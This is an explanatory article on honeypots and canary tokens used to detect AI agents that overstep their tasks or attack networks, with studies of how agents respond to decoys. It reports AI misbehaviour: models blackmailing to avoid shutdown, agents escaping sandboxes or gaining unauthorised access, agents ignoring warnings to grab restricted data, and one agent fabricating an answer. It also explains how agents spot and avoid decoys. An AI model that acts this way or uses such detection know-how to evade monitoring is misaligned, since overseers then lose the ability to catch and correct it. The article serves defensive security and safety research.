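# Honeypots on real infrastructure and canary tokens for catching misbehaving AI agents

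## What is a honeypot on real infrastructure?

A honeypot is a system or situation set up as bait to detect whoever takes it. Computer security teams have used honeypots against human intruders since the 1980s. Security teams and AI developers now also use them on AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. While looking for context, the agent finds a file named credentials.legacy in the folder where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. The file contains a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The test has nothing to do with the cloud, but the agent tries the key anyway. The key doesn't open anything, and a few minutes later the developer gets an email with the time of the attempt and the network address it came from. The security guide *Plant Honeytokens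 to Detect Intrusions* recommends this file as bait for intruders. The essay *Honeypots for AI Agents* argues for planting similar bait for agents, which can usually read far more than their task requires because they run under the account of the person who started them.

The key in the file is a canary token, a decoy item (a key, file, link or address) that sends an alert when someone uses it. Canary tokens are often called honeytokens. A decoy credential is a canary token in the form of a password, key or login that opens nothing of value, and an agent trips it by using it. Here, AWS logs the attempt to use the key, and a monitoring service watches the log for the developer.

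The alert does not show why the agent reached for the key. *Honeypots for AI Agents* gives three possible reasons. The agent may have collected the file along with everything else, or decided in good faith that it was relevant. It may have obeyed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page or document for the agent to read. Or someone may have tampered with the model or the software around it. AI safety researchers worry about a fourth possibility, scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its developers and users do not endorse.

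When an agent leaves the key alone, its behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it may believe it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers call this belief evaluation awareness. A model that recognises the bait may avoid it only for that reason, so its restraint is poor evidence of what it would do with a real key. Much of the interest in real infrastructure comes from the hope that it will give models less reason to suspect a test.

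### Four degrees of realism

Traps for AI agents differ in how much of what the agent interacts with is real. Written scenarios are the least real, since everything in them is text. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave models harmless jobs such as managing the email of a company. The company and its emails were invented, and in some versions the model learned of a plan to replace it. Nobody told the models to do harm, but some did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios from that study in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown.

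At the next level, the agent has tools, but software or another model makes up what they return. The agent can list a folder or run a program and get a plausible result, even though the folder doesn't exist and the program never runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast four models as research assistants inside a leading AI lab and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from actual use.

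A sealed range is a network of real machines or cloud accounts built for tests and cut off from everything else. Commands actually run there, and a stolen key can open something. Tracebit, a company that sells canary tokens, built an imitation of a corporate AWS environment with enough configuration mistakes to allow ten different attacks. It then ran AI agents in the environment with and without decoys (Help Net Security, *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026). Anthropic's test Siren starts in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) give models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and leave something useful for the task outside. An agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world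 (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026).

Live decoys are at the top of the scale. They sit in an environment where people or agents are doing real work. The key in credentials.legacy is an example. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 3, 2026) describes a newer form that combines canary tokens with hooks into inference, the process by which a model generates its output. This combination lets the system detect and stop an agent that has exceeded its task or left its sandbox.

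Only sealed ranges and live decoys count as real infrastructure, because in both the agent acts on machines or accounts that exist. Written scenarios and simulated tools are simulated honeypots, however detailed they are. The two real kinds suit different bait. In a sealed range, a stolen password can work, and researchers can watch what the agent does with the access. A live decoy must not give access to the systems around it, because those belong to someone.

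### Outsiders' agents and one's own

Honeypots for AI agents have two uses, and the evidence for one often says little about the other.

A network's owner can plant decoys to catch AI agents that attackers send to break in. AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors under the name MadPot. One of them imitated a server that offers tools to AI agents, including a tool for obtaining cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, a Czech trade-press report, describes a visitor that asked for the list of tools, used the right one to steal decoy credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, and was testing the credentials within ten seconds. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script could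 not have called tools it had never seen.

The other use is to catch a developer's own agents when they overstep. Siren does this before a model's release, and Anthropic's canary tokens are meant to do it while an agent is working. Both uses have support among AI companies. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, OpenAI recommends deception against offensive agents, and Google DeepMind proposes honeypots to detect misaligned ones.

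The owner of a network seldom knows which model an intruder is running and cannot read its reasoning, but has little reason to wonder whether the intruder meant well, since nobody invited it. A developer can read its own agent's record and shut the agent down. But the developer also gave the agent its access, and an agent with broad permissions and a vague task can come across a decoy without meaning harm. Prompt injection makes these cases harder to tell apart, because it lets an outsider use the developer's agent for the outsider's own purposes.

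The instructions also differ. Tracebit told its agents to explore an environment it had built for them to attack. When such an agent takes a decoy credential, we learn that the decoy looks worth stealing. A developer worried about scheming needs to know whether an agent with an ordinary coding job would steal it, which this test can't establish.

### From Stoll's memos to Canarytokens

Every part of this technique was in use before AI agents existed. In August 1986, an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Clifford Stoll and his colleagues decided to let him keep his access and watch what he did. Over the next ten months, they saw him try to break into about 450 computers and succeed with more than 30, but he never stayed connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace the call.

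*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how a laboratory's team left invented memos on an obscure machine for an intruder to read. The memos were about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Only the files' owner and the system manager could open them, which kept colleagues from reading them by accident, and an alarm went off if anyone did open them. The intruder spent more than an hour on the memos, and the technicians completed the trace. The files also offered further documents by post from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, a letter addressed to her arrived from someone in the United States asking to join the mailing list. The bait had exposed a second person, whom the laboratory had never seen on its network.

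Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories used a similar trick in January 1991, when an intruder tried to exploit a known hole in the company's mail software to fetch its password file. *An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1992) describes how he sent the intruder a fake password file and kept him busy for several months in a "Jail", a walled-off part of a machine built for watching him. *Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2003) credits Stoll and Cheswick with introducing the idea. By 1999, Lance Spitzner's own Honeynet Project had turned watching intruders into a research discipline with published methods, which later included rules for containing them.

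Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates services and operating systems well enough to record attempts to connect. Spitzner gives Honeyd and Specter as examples in a companion article from the same spring. A high-interaction honeypot lets the intruder break in and work, often on a complete computer. To build one, CSO Magazine (2003) suggested connecting a machine with an unpatched copy of Windows or Linux to the internet, putting a separate monitor on the line because intruders tamper with the machine's own logs, and waiting. The level of interaction is independent of the degrees of realism described above. MadPot's sensors, for example, imitate the systems they advertise but are on the open internet, so an attacker's agent interacts with a small simulation on real infrastructure.

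The use of decoy data as well as decoy machines dates to February 21, 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros suggested decoy accounts and documents in a mailing-list exchange with Spitzner, *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (2003), and proposed calling them honeytokens. Spitzner had never thought of the idea and was delighted. His essay on honeytokens, which Symantec (2003) published that summer, starts by defining a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource", a definition that includes data as well as computers.

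Spitzner's main example is a hospital. Hundreds of staff may look at patient records, and it is nearly impossible to work out who should have access to which ones. The hospital therefore adds a fake record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No one has a reason to open it, so anyone who does is probably snooping. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. It is very hard to list everything a coding agent may legitimately do, but easy to name one key that it has no legitimate reason to use.

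Spitzner thought honeytokens would be useful mainly against insiders, who already have access and know the systems. An AI agent on a developer's machine is in the same position. In the Symantec text, he also cautioned that the person who copied the decoy file may be a confused employee looking in the wrong place, so defenders should establish intent by other means.

Single decoys later spread much more widely than decoy systems. Tracebit's *Deception Technology* attributes this to the labour that decoy systems require. Someone has to build the false host, make its services convincing, isolate it so that an intruder cannot launch attacks from it, and study what it records. Mostly only researchers and a few rich security teams had the resources for that. A canary token keeps only the alert. Tracebit sells a product in this area, but Spitzner had made much the same point in 2003, when a honeytoken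 needed no more than a bogus record or file. In 2015 the security company Thinkst made decoys available to almost anyone with Canarytokens, a free service that generates a decoy on request and sends a message when something touches it.

A single decoy records little beyond the moment of contact, which is often enough for someone defending a network. A developer studying a model usually wants to know whether the model then reports the unguarded access, takes only what the task needs, or keeps going. Siren was built to find this out, which requires a whole environment. AI research has therefore revived the expensive kind of honeypot that most security teams did without.

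### What realism costs

Developers move a test from simulation to real infrastructure to increase fidelity, the resemblance between the test and the conditions in which the agent will work, but real machines do not guarantee it. UK AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

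Using real infrastructure has three drawbacks, the most serious of which is the risk of damage. Stoll's intruder, whom the laboratory was deliberately letting in, unknowingly caused the loss of data from a physics experiment and used the laboratory's computers to reach military sites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. These evaluations were not honeypots, but a sealed range relies on the same kind of isolation.

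The second difficulty is containment, which means keeping an agent in a trap from harming anything outside it. Stoll's team had an operator on a pager who could cut the intruder off, or inject noise into the line when he began to download something sensitive. That worked against a patient human on a slow connection, but an operator on a pager can't respond in time to an agent that tests stolen credentials within ten seconds.

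A decoy also needs upkeep, because it has to keep matching its surroundings without a "tell", a detail that gives it away. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, cite a study that found the same string of characters in AWS keys from Thinkst's service, so anyone who knew the string could recognize the bait without using it. Upkeep is harder in cloud environments because many companies rebuild theirs automatically from code, sometimes every night. A decoy placed by hand either disappears at the next rebuild or, as Tracebit points out, remains as the only object in the account that no template defines.

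## How does a decoy credential raise an alarm?

The key in credentials.legacy is a real AWS key belonging to a real AWS user. It is a decoy only because that user has no permissions. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) describes how the company's free service creates and monitors such keys.

To request a key, a person supplies an email address and a note of where the key will go. A small program then creates a new user in an AWS account that Thinkst owns, gives the user no privileges and generates a key for it. The key consists of an identifier and a secret, and a request to AWS needs both. The person saves the key in a file where Amazon's tools, or anyone hunting for credentials, would look.

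An agent that finds the file can try the key with Amazon's command-line tool or a few lines of code. AWS then receives a request in the decoy user's name. It refuses nearly all such requests, but it answers GetCallerIdentity, a call that returns the user and account behind a key. The call needs no permissions, and according to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* it works even when an administrator has explicitly denied it. Tools that check stolen keys rely on this call, so a decoy key passes the usual test of whether a key is live, and running the test sets off the alarm.

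AWS records the request in CloudTrail, its log of activity in an account. CloudTrail forwards the entry to CloudWatch, a monitoring service, where a rule picks out requests from ordinary users, not the account's owner. A rule this broad is practical only in an account where every ordinary user is a decoy. A match starts another small program, which passes the entry to Thinkst's server. The server then emails the person who planted the key.

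The email contains the time and network address of the attempt, the owner's note, and the user agent, a line of text that a program uses to identify itself. The log entry also includes the AWS service and function that the caller requested. Snare's *Canary Tokens for the Agentic Era*, by the makers of a newer kind of decoy, points out that the user agent often reveals the software behind a call. Boto3, the standard library for calling AWS from Python, is easy to recognise, but many ordinary scripts use it too, and nothing in the alert identifies the model.

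Companies can also build such keys themselves. The security company Rapid7 (2016) published instructions and suggested using a dummy AWS account, separate from a company's normal systems, for extra safety. The separation helps because a user without permissions of its own can still have access to other resources in the account. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* explains that a rule attached to one of those resources can let the decoy user in by accident. Tracebit therefore recommends a policy that explicitly denies the user everything.

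### Why the alert can be late

An alert from a decoy AWS key usually arrives minutes after the key is used. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives a delay of 2 to 30 minutes and attributes it to Amazon's logging. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* states that log entries are delivered in about five minutes on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time.

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, used a week of data from Tracebit's own accounts to measure how long CloudTrail entries took to reach Amazon's file storage. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. These figures are only a rough guide to the delay in Thinkst's alerts, because Thinkst's design uses a different route.

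Cox thinks CloudTrail sends entries in batches. The first event starts a five-minute timer, later events join the batch, and CloudTrail writes the file when the timer ends. In the quietest region Cox examined, nearly every entry took the full five minutes. If Cox is right, a small decoy account will tend to have longer delays because it has hardly any other traffic. Cox wondered whether making a harmless call every 30 seconds would shorten them.

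An AI agent can do a lot in five minutes. Computertrends reports that the visitor that stole decoy credentials from AWS's MadPot sensor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about 37 every five minutes.

CloudTrail also leaves some calls out of its log. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup that compares the log with an AWS report of when each key was last used. If the report shows a more recent use, Thinkst sends an alert. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours, and it includes the service but not the function or the caller's address. A use that appears only in the report is a stronger sign of bad intent than one that CloudTrail logs, since it suggests that someone was trying to avoid the log.

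### What sets off other decoys

Other decoys respond to different events, and most are faster. DNS is the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Canarytokens' *DNS Canarytoken* is a unique name that raises an alarm when any program looks it up, even if the program never connects to anything. The defender can hide one in a configuration file as the address of a database. The name can also carry about 125 bytes of extra data, enough to identify the machine or incident.

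A decoy web link raises an alarm when a person or program fetches it, a decoy Word or PDF file when someone opens it, and a decoy database dump when someone imports it. Links raise the most false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, because people click on them and automated build and indexing programs fetch any address they find.

Decoy tool servers are meant specifically for AI agents. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and keep a list of available servers in a configuration file. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds a fake server called "vault" to that list. It offers one tool for reading secrets and another for querying a production database. The defender gets separate alerts when a visitor connects, requests the list of tools and calls one. The last alert includes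 the visitor's input to the tool, such as a database query for administrators' email addresses. The secrets tool returns a fake AWS key, and if the defender uses a canary token as that key, a later attempt to use it sends another alert.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds decoy tools to the agent's own tool list, with names such as admin_shell and system_key_dump. The paper treats any call to one as certain proof of a prompt injection because the tools have no legitimate purpose. This inference is too strong, since an agent might call admin_shell because it needs a command line and the name looks right.

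Snare, an open-source program, instead raises an alarm when a program requests a credential. Amazon's tools let users store a command in place of a key. When a tool needs to log in, it runs the command and takes the key from its output, as AWS's *Process credential provider* explains. Companies use this to fetch keys from their own password systems. Snare plants a login profile whose command contacts Snare's server and then returns a fake key.

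Snare's *Credential-use tripwires for AI agents* gives a timeline for an agent that tries to list a company's storage through such a profile. The tool starts looking for the credential at 0.01 seconds, and the command runs and sends the alert at about the same time. The tool receives the fake key at 0.02 seconds and fails to list anything at 0.03. The alert doesn't depend on AWS's log, so it isn't delayed by waiting for the log.

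This speed comes with two limitations. Trevor acknowledges in *There's an AWS feature nobody uses for detection. I fixed that* that if a firewall blocks the connection to Snare's server, the command still returns the fake key but no alert goes out. Snare also alerts only when the profile runs, so someone who copies the fake key out of the command and sends it straight to AWS will get an error without triggering an alert. A Thinkst key, by contrast, can raise an alarm wherever it is used, but only after AWS has logged the call.

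Snare also marks some alerts "Likely AI agent". In Trevor's example, the label is based on the request coming from a cloud provider's network. Many ordinary programs run there too, so the label is little more than a guess.

### Reading, trying and using

An agent can do three things with a decoy, and each means something quite different. It can read the decoy, which brings the contents into its context. It can test whether the decoy works. Or it can use the decoy for something further, such as copying data or sending email.

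| Decoy | Reading | Trying | Further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key | No alert | Alert | Alert, with the function requested |
| DNS name | No alert | Alert on lookup | Not recorded |
| Web link | No alert for seeing the address | Alert on fetching | Not recorded |
| Document | Alert on opening | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Decoy tool server | No alert for reading the configuration file | Alert on connecting or listing tools | Alert on calling a tool, with what the caller typed |
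| Snare's AWS profile | No alert | Alert | Not recorded |

Most decoys don't raise an alarm when an agent reads them, and this is probably the right choice for AI agents. An agent told to explore a project may read every file it can open within seconds, so most alarms on reading would come from ordinary exploration. A developer who wants to know whether an agent read a decoy can search the agent's record of commands and results.

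ai.rud.is (2026) tracked decoy AWS credentials that thieves had taken from honeypots. On August 29, nineteen requests to run one of Amazon's language models arrived ten seconds after AWS had issued the key. On September 3, a separate operator made 34 calls in a single second, asking about limits on sending email and settings for text messages. One identity check succeeded in each burst, and AWS denied everything else. The identity checks alone would have shown only that someone had tested the key, but the denied calls also showed that the first operator wanted free use of a language model and the second probably wanted a way to send bulk messages.

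The requests made with a decoy key can help a developer judge how much to blame their own agent. An agent that makes one identity check may be trying to find out what a stray key is for. That explanation is much harder to believe if the agent then requests a list of customer files. The developer can see the difference even if every request fails.

### Where to put a decoy

A decoy only works if the agent comes across it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small web service holding invented records and let a language model attack it. The service had a debugging page that leaked a working key, and decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a false key. The model took the working key and exported the records in six requests, without accessing any decoys. This was a single session in each of two setups, so it shows that an agent can miss decoys but not how often it will.

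Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a decoy, which a smaller model used in 19 of 20 sessions. The instructions had pointed the model to the page with the decoy, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents find decoys. It suggests that a decoy works better in a place the agent has to visit than in one it can skip.

A pointer can lead an agent to a decoy it would not otherwise come across. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests adding a line to a README file, the document that introduces a software project, or to the instruction files that agents read before starting work. The line might mention an internal dashboard or a key for "admin" diagnostics. More agents will then find the decoy, but each alarm will be weaker evidence of misbehavior, because an agent that follows a link in its own instructions is doing what it should. To help detect overstepping, a pointer has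 to mention the credential without suggesting that the task calls for it.

Owners also have to keep their own tools from setting off the decoys. Tracebit advises against making a decoy key the default login on an engineer's machine, where routine commands would trigger an alert. Zeltser warns that the owner's agent will connect to a decoy tool server in every session unless the owner marks the server as disabled. One of Snare's optional decoys, a fake source of Python packages, triggers an alert whenever the developer installs any package.

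Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in one of the software company's automated workflows in April 2025 and stole a batch of secrets. The intruder then ran them through TruffleHog, a program that checks whether stolen keys work. One was a carefully placed decoy, and TruffleHog's identity check on it set off an alert that showed where the intruder had got in. Grafana contained the intrusion within minutes. It was using Thinkst's paid decoy keys because TruffleHog recognises the free ones without trying them, which sets off no alert.

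Some of Grafana's staff set off decoys by accident before the company announced them. Grafana recommends telling staff about decoys and listing their names and locations in the company wiki. This reduces false alarms but may alert an intruder to the decoys. The risk is greater with AI agents, because a company may well have given its agents access to the wiki.

### One token for each agent

Grafana had put one decoy at the level of the whole organisation and a different one in each code repository. An alert from the organisation-level decoy shows that someone has broken in, but only an alert from a repository's decoy shows where. As a general rule, each token should be planted in only one place so that an alert identifies the location.

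Suppose a company runs three agents on one server. One repairs failing tests, one updates documentation and one sorts bug reports. Each has its own account and can't read the others' files. The company creates three AWS users without permissions, named svc-41, svc-67 and svc-82, and puts one user's key in each agent's home folder. It keeps a private table of which user goes with which agent.

At 14:07, the company receives an alert that svc-67 called GetCallerIdentity from the server's address at 14:03, using Boto3. The table links svc-67 to the documentation agent. All three agents share that address and library, so if they had also shared one key, the company would know only that something on the server had tried it.

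The alert identifies only the key, and the company infers which agent used it from where it had put the key. This inference fails if the agents can read each other's folders, or if the documentation agent copied its key into a shared log where another agent found it. If all three keys had triggered alerts within a second, a program scanning the whole server would be a better explanation than three agents misbehaving at once.

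The user names in the example are deliberately bland because anyone who tries a key can see the name of its user. Tracebit advises against putting sensitive information in the name and suggests keeping the details in a separate database. A name like "docs-agent-decoy" would also reveal the trap.

An agent that runs many times a day needs a new token for each run. If runs shared a token, an alert would identify the agent but not the session in which it took the key, since it might have saved the key in its notes a week earlier. AWS allows 5,000 users per account with two keys each, or 10,000 permanent keys, which a large developer could use up quickly. Temporary keys have no such limit. They expire after at most 36 hours, so an alert also shows that the theft was recent. However, AWS doesn't report when a temporary key was last used, so Thinkst's backup check won't work with them.

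The security company Dragos gave every item its own token, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. From July to November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. In the worst case, a couple of hundred AWS keys leaked, and thieves tested some within hours. Someone opened a few of the web links months after Dragos sent the only prompt that contained them. With a shared token, Dragos would have learned that a provider was leaking, but not which one.

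### What to do when a decoy trips

A silent alert notifies the owner, but not the agent, that the decoy has been used. This suits research because the agent carries on as before and the owner can see what it does next. In live systems, however, the danger remains until a person reacts. Trevor acknowledges that after trying Snare's fake key, an agent may find a real one beside it, and that the alert only gives the owner a chance to stop the agent and cancel the real keys in time.

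Revoking access is much faster when software does it. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to the service holding the records, so that an alert cut off whichever client had triggered it. The decoy sent alerts directly to the service, so there was no wait for a cloud provider's log. The attacking client had a valid key for the records, but the service was refusing its requests within 303 milliseconds of the decoy login. Meanwhile, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

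Revocation did not prevent any thefts in Ghifiardi's main experiment. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open, and in none when the leak was closed or replaced with a decoy. The decoy also showed who had tried to steal them and provided a way to shut that client out. These were small models attacking a toy service, but the reasoning should carry over to larger models, since a decoy does not fix weaknesses elsewhere in the system.

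Ghifiardi also found that automatic revocation can lock out a legitimate agent. In one case, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but looked at the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the penalty narrow and reversible. In these experiments, the penalty lasted 15 minutes and applied only to the client that had used the decoy.

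A visible warning is milder. The agent learns that it has touched something forbidden but can still continue its task, so an agent that strayed in good faith can correct itself. But in a November 2026 test by the security lab Irregular, agents warned by a tripwire still obtained the restricted data in 107 of 120 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*. A warning also alerts the agent to the monitoring, which makes its later behaviour less useful as evidence.

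Stopping the run is the most drastic response, and Anthropic designed its combination of honeytokens and inference hooks to make it possible. The alarm must arrive within seconds, which rules out an AWS key that depends on CloudTrail. Stopping the run also discards any legitimate work the agent was doing, so false alarms are harmful. A developer who wants evidence of what the agent does next has to let the run continue, which is safe only if the agent can't reach anything of value.

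## Do attacking AI agents fall for decoys?

These responses are useful only if the agent touches the decoy. The simplest way to test this is to plant decoys in a network and order agents to break into it. Security companies have run most of the published tests, and Tracebit has run the largest. In a post about its research, Tracebit called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself. It had designed its decoys to fool clever people, and feared that a model could go through enough data to notice a decoy that didn't match its surroundings or that nobody had used for six months.

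### Tracebit's 951 runs

In the first study, which Brucato (2026) summarises in *Webinar*, Tracebit gave ten leading models limited access to its sealed test range in AWS and ran 951 attacks. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, which give control of the whole account. Brucato reports that in 95.9% of runs a decoy raised an alert before the attack succeeded. The alert came a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

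The 95.9% is a share of only what Brucato elsewhere calls "compromising runs", those in which the agent succeeded. Brucato doesn't say how many of the 951 runs these were. The alert came late or never in about 20 runs if half of the 951 ended in a compromise, and in about 39 if all of them did.

This share is useful to a company worried about break-ins, because failed attacks do little harm. But it is a poor measure of how often agents fall for decoys. An agent usually has to look through much of an account to gain administrator rights, which makes it more likely to touch a decoy. The share also excludes agents that became suspicious and gave up early.

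The timings are also a little uncertain. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the top models took 14 minutes to reach a critical action, but that may be easier to reach than administrator rights, and the figure covers a smaller group of models. The eight-minute lead also depends on whether Tracebit timed the agent's contact with the decoy or the arrival of the alert. If it timed the contact, the usual delay in AWS's log would shorten the lead by two and a half to five minutes.

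### What changes when agents expect decoys

Tracebit also tried telling agents that they might be facing deception. Cox says this made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, but gives no figure. Cox adds that defenders can't use this method, because attackers write their own agents' instructions.

The warned agents may have recognised the decoys and avoided them, or they may have become more cautious about everything. Research on people supports the second explanation. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a study of 130 professional red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. Those who knew that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably tell which items were decoys. But agents can also recognise decoys. The university team's own agents identified 97% of honeypots when their prompt explained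 known signs of deception, compared with 19% when it didn't.

Tracebit's later study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), covers 773 runs by seven models, with up to two hours for each run. When the account contained only ordinary decoys, 70 of 71 runs achieved at least one of nine objectives, which included reading protected data and gaining privileges. The ordinary decoys may have sent alerts, but they did almost nothing to stop the attacks.

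Tracebit then added a false security report that named real, exploitable targets as decoys. Across four of the models, runs that achieved an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, missing the real targets because they took them for bait. A suspicious agent may do less harm, but it may also touch fewer decoys, which makes it harder to catch.

The report was one of nine added traps. When Tracebit used all nine together, 13 of 70 runs achieved an objective. OpenAI's Astra made ten of those 70 runs and achieved an objective in eight. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published techniques to end up in new models' training data.

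### Agents that search everything

ARTEX is an open-source program that lets an attacker give a team of AI agents a goal and leave them to pursue it. Its developer withdrew it in October 2026, but modified copies were already circulating. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that one such copy touched at least one decoy in each of 59 runs on the company's AWS range. The runs used six models, with nine traps in place.

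| Model in ARTEX | Median time to first decoy | Runs that achieved an objective | Median time to first objective, in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

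For every model that achieved an objective, the gap between triggering the first decoy and achieving the first objective was more than ten minutes. The gap would probably be shorter with ordinary decoys, because Tracebit designed several of the traps to waste the agents' time. Without any decoys or traps, 58 of 60 runs achieved an objective.

ARTEX is also easy to catch with decoys. Google's investigators, whose work Tracebit cites, say such programs sacrifice stealth for speed. In one real intrusion, an ARTEX agent listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. An agent that examines nearly everything it finds will almost always touch a decoy, so the perfect score is weak evidence that decoys would catch an agent that picks its targets.

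The software around a model also seems to matter. Astra achieved an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in the October study, but in none of its ten runs inside ARTEX. With so few runs, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to ARTEX.

Thinkst's decoy, Agent Provocateur, is a web server that greets visiting agents, offers to help with their goals and asks them questions. It raises an alert when an agent cooperates. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents running on a range of open and commercial models tripped the company's decoys "100% of the time" on its internal test networks.

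Thinkst sells Agent Provocateur, and its announcement doesn't include the models tested or the number of runs. With 20 runs, a decoy that catches 86% of agents would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. With 300 runs, a decoy would have to catch 99% of agents to have the same chance of a perfect score. Thinkst also found that agents can give false answers to its questions. When asked for a fingerprint of its machine's login key, one agent made one up.

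### Suspecting a trap and taking it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) reports that models often notice a trap and attack it anyway. The three researchers work for the security company Horizon3.ai, which tested 21 models from ten providers without using a live network. Each model read 174 short pieces of the kind of information attackers gather, such as file listings and web server replies, and marked what it would attack. Some of the lines were traps. The study counts 10,962 decisions, which is the number 21 models would produce if each answered every question three times.

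The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers in an earlier study. When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73% of the time. Models that noticed more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%.

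The 73% may overstate how often models knowingly attack a trap. In one of the paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys, then attacked another line without noticing that it was also a trap. In another example, which fits the claim better, Claude Opus 4.7 saw a web server advertising a very old version of its software, noted that this might be a honeypot, and judged it worth probing anyway.

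That judgement makes sense in a written exercise, where marking a trap has no consequences. The models also found more of the real weaknesses than the human participants did, 77.6% against 44%, so they may just have marked more lines. In Tracebit's live runs, by contrast, agents that believed the false report left real targets alone. Models can evidently act on a suspicion, at least when a document tells them plainly what to avoid.

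Horizon3.ai's results are therefore weak evidence for its advice to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere. That advice may work against an agent that gains from every guess and loses nothing by guessing wrong, but an agent trying to avoid detection has good reason to leave obvious bait alone.

### Decoys that disrupt the agent

Some decoys also try to stop an attack. The main academic work on this is *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They developed 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory. Some of the techniques hide real assets behind misleading information, some use canary tokens designed for language models, and others trap an agent in a loop.

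The university team tested its defences on 11 capture-the-flag machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers for hacking practice, and the defences held on all of them. This 100% is not directly comparable with Tracebit's 95.9%, which measures how often an alarm went off before the agent took over the account. Capture-the-flag machines are also much smaller than a company's cloud account, so an agent on one has fewer ways around a trap.

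In July 2026 Tracebit tested a simpler method that it calls a context bomb. It is a short text, placed inside a decoy, that mentions a subject the attacking model's safety guardrails forbid. When an agent exploring the account reads the decoy, either the model refuses to continue or the model's provider blocks the request. Reading the decoy also raises an alert, because Tracebit's decoy is an entry in AWS's store for secrets, and AWS can log each request to read one.

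Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs by five models, some in an account without decoys and some in an account with one decoy containing the text. At least one attack succeeded in 91% of the runs without the decoy and 15% of the runs with it. Agents gained administrator rights in 57% of the runs without the decoy and 5% of the runs with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, those rates were 93% and zero.

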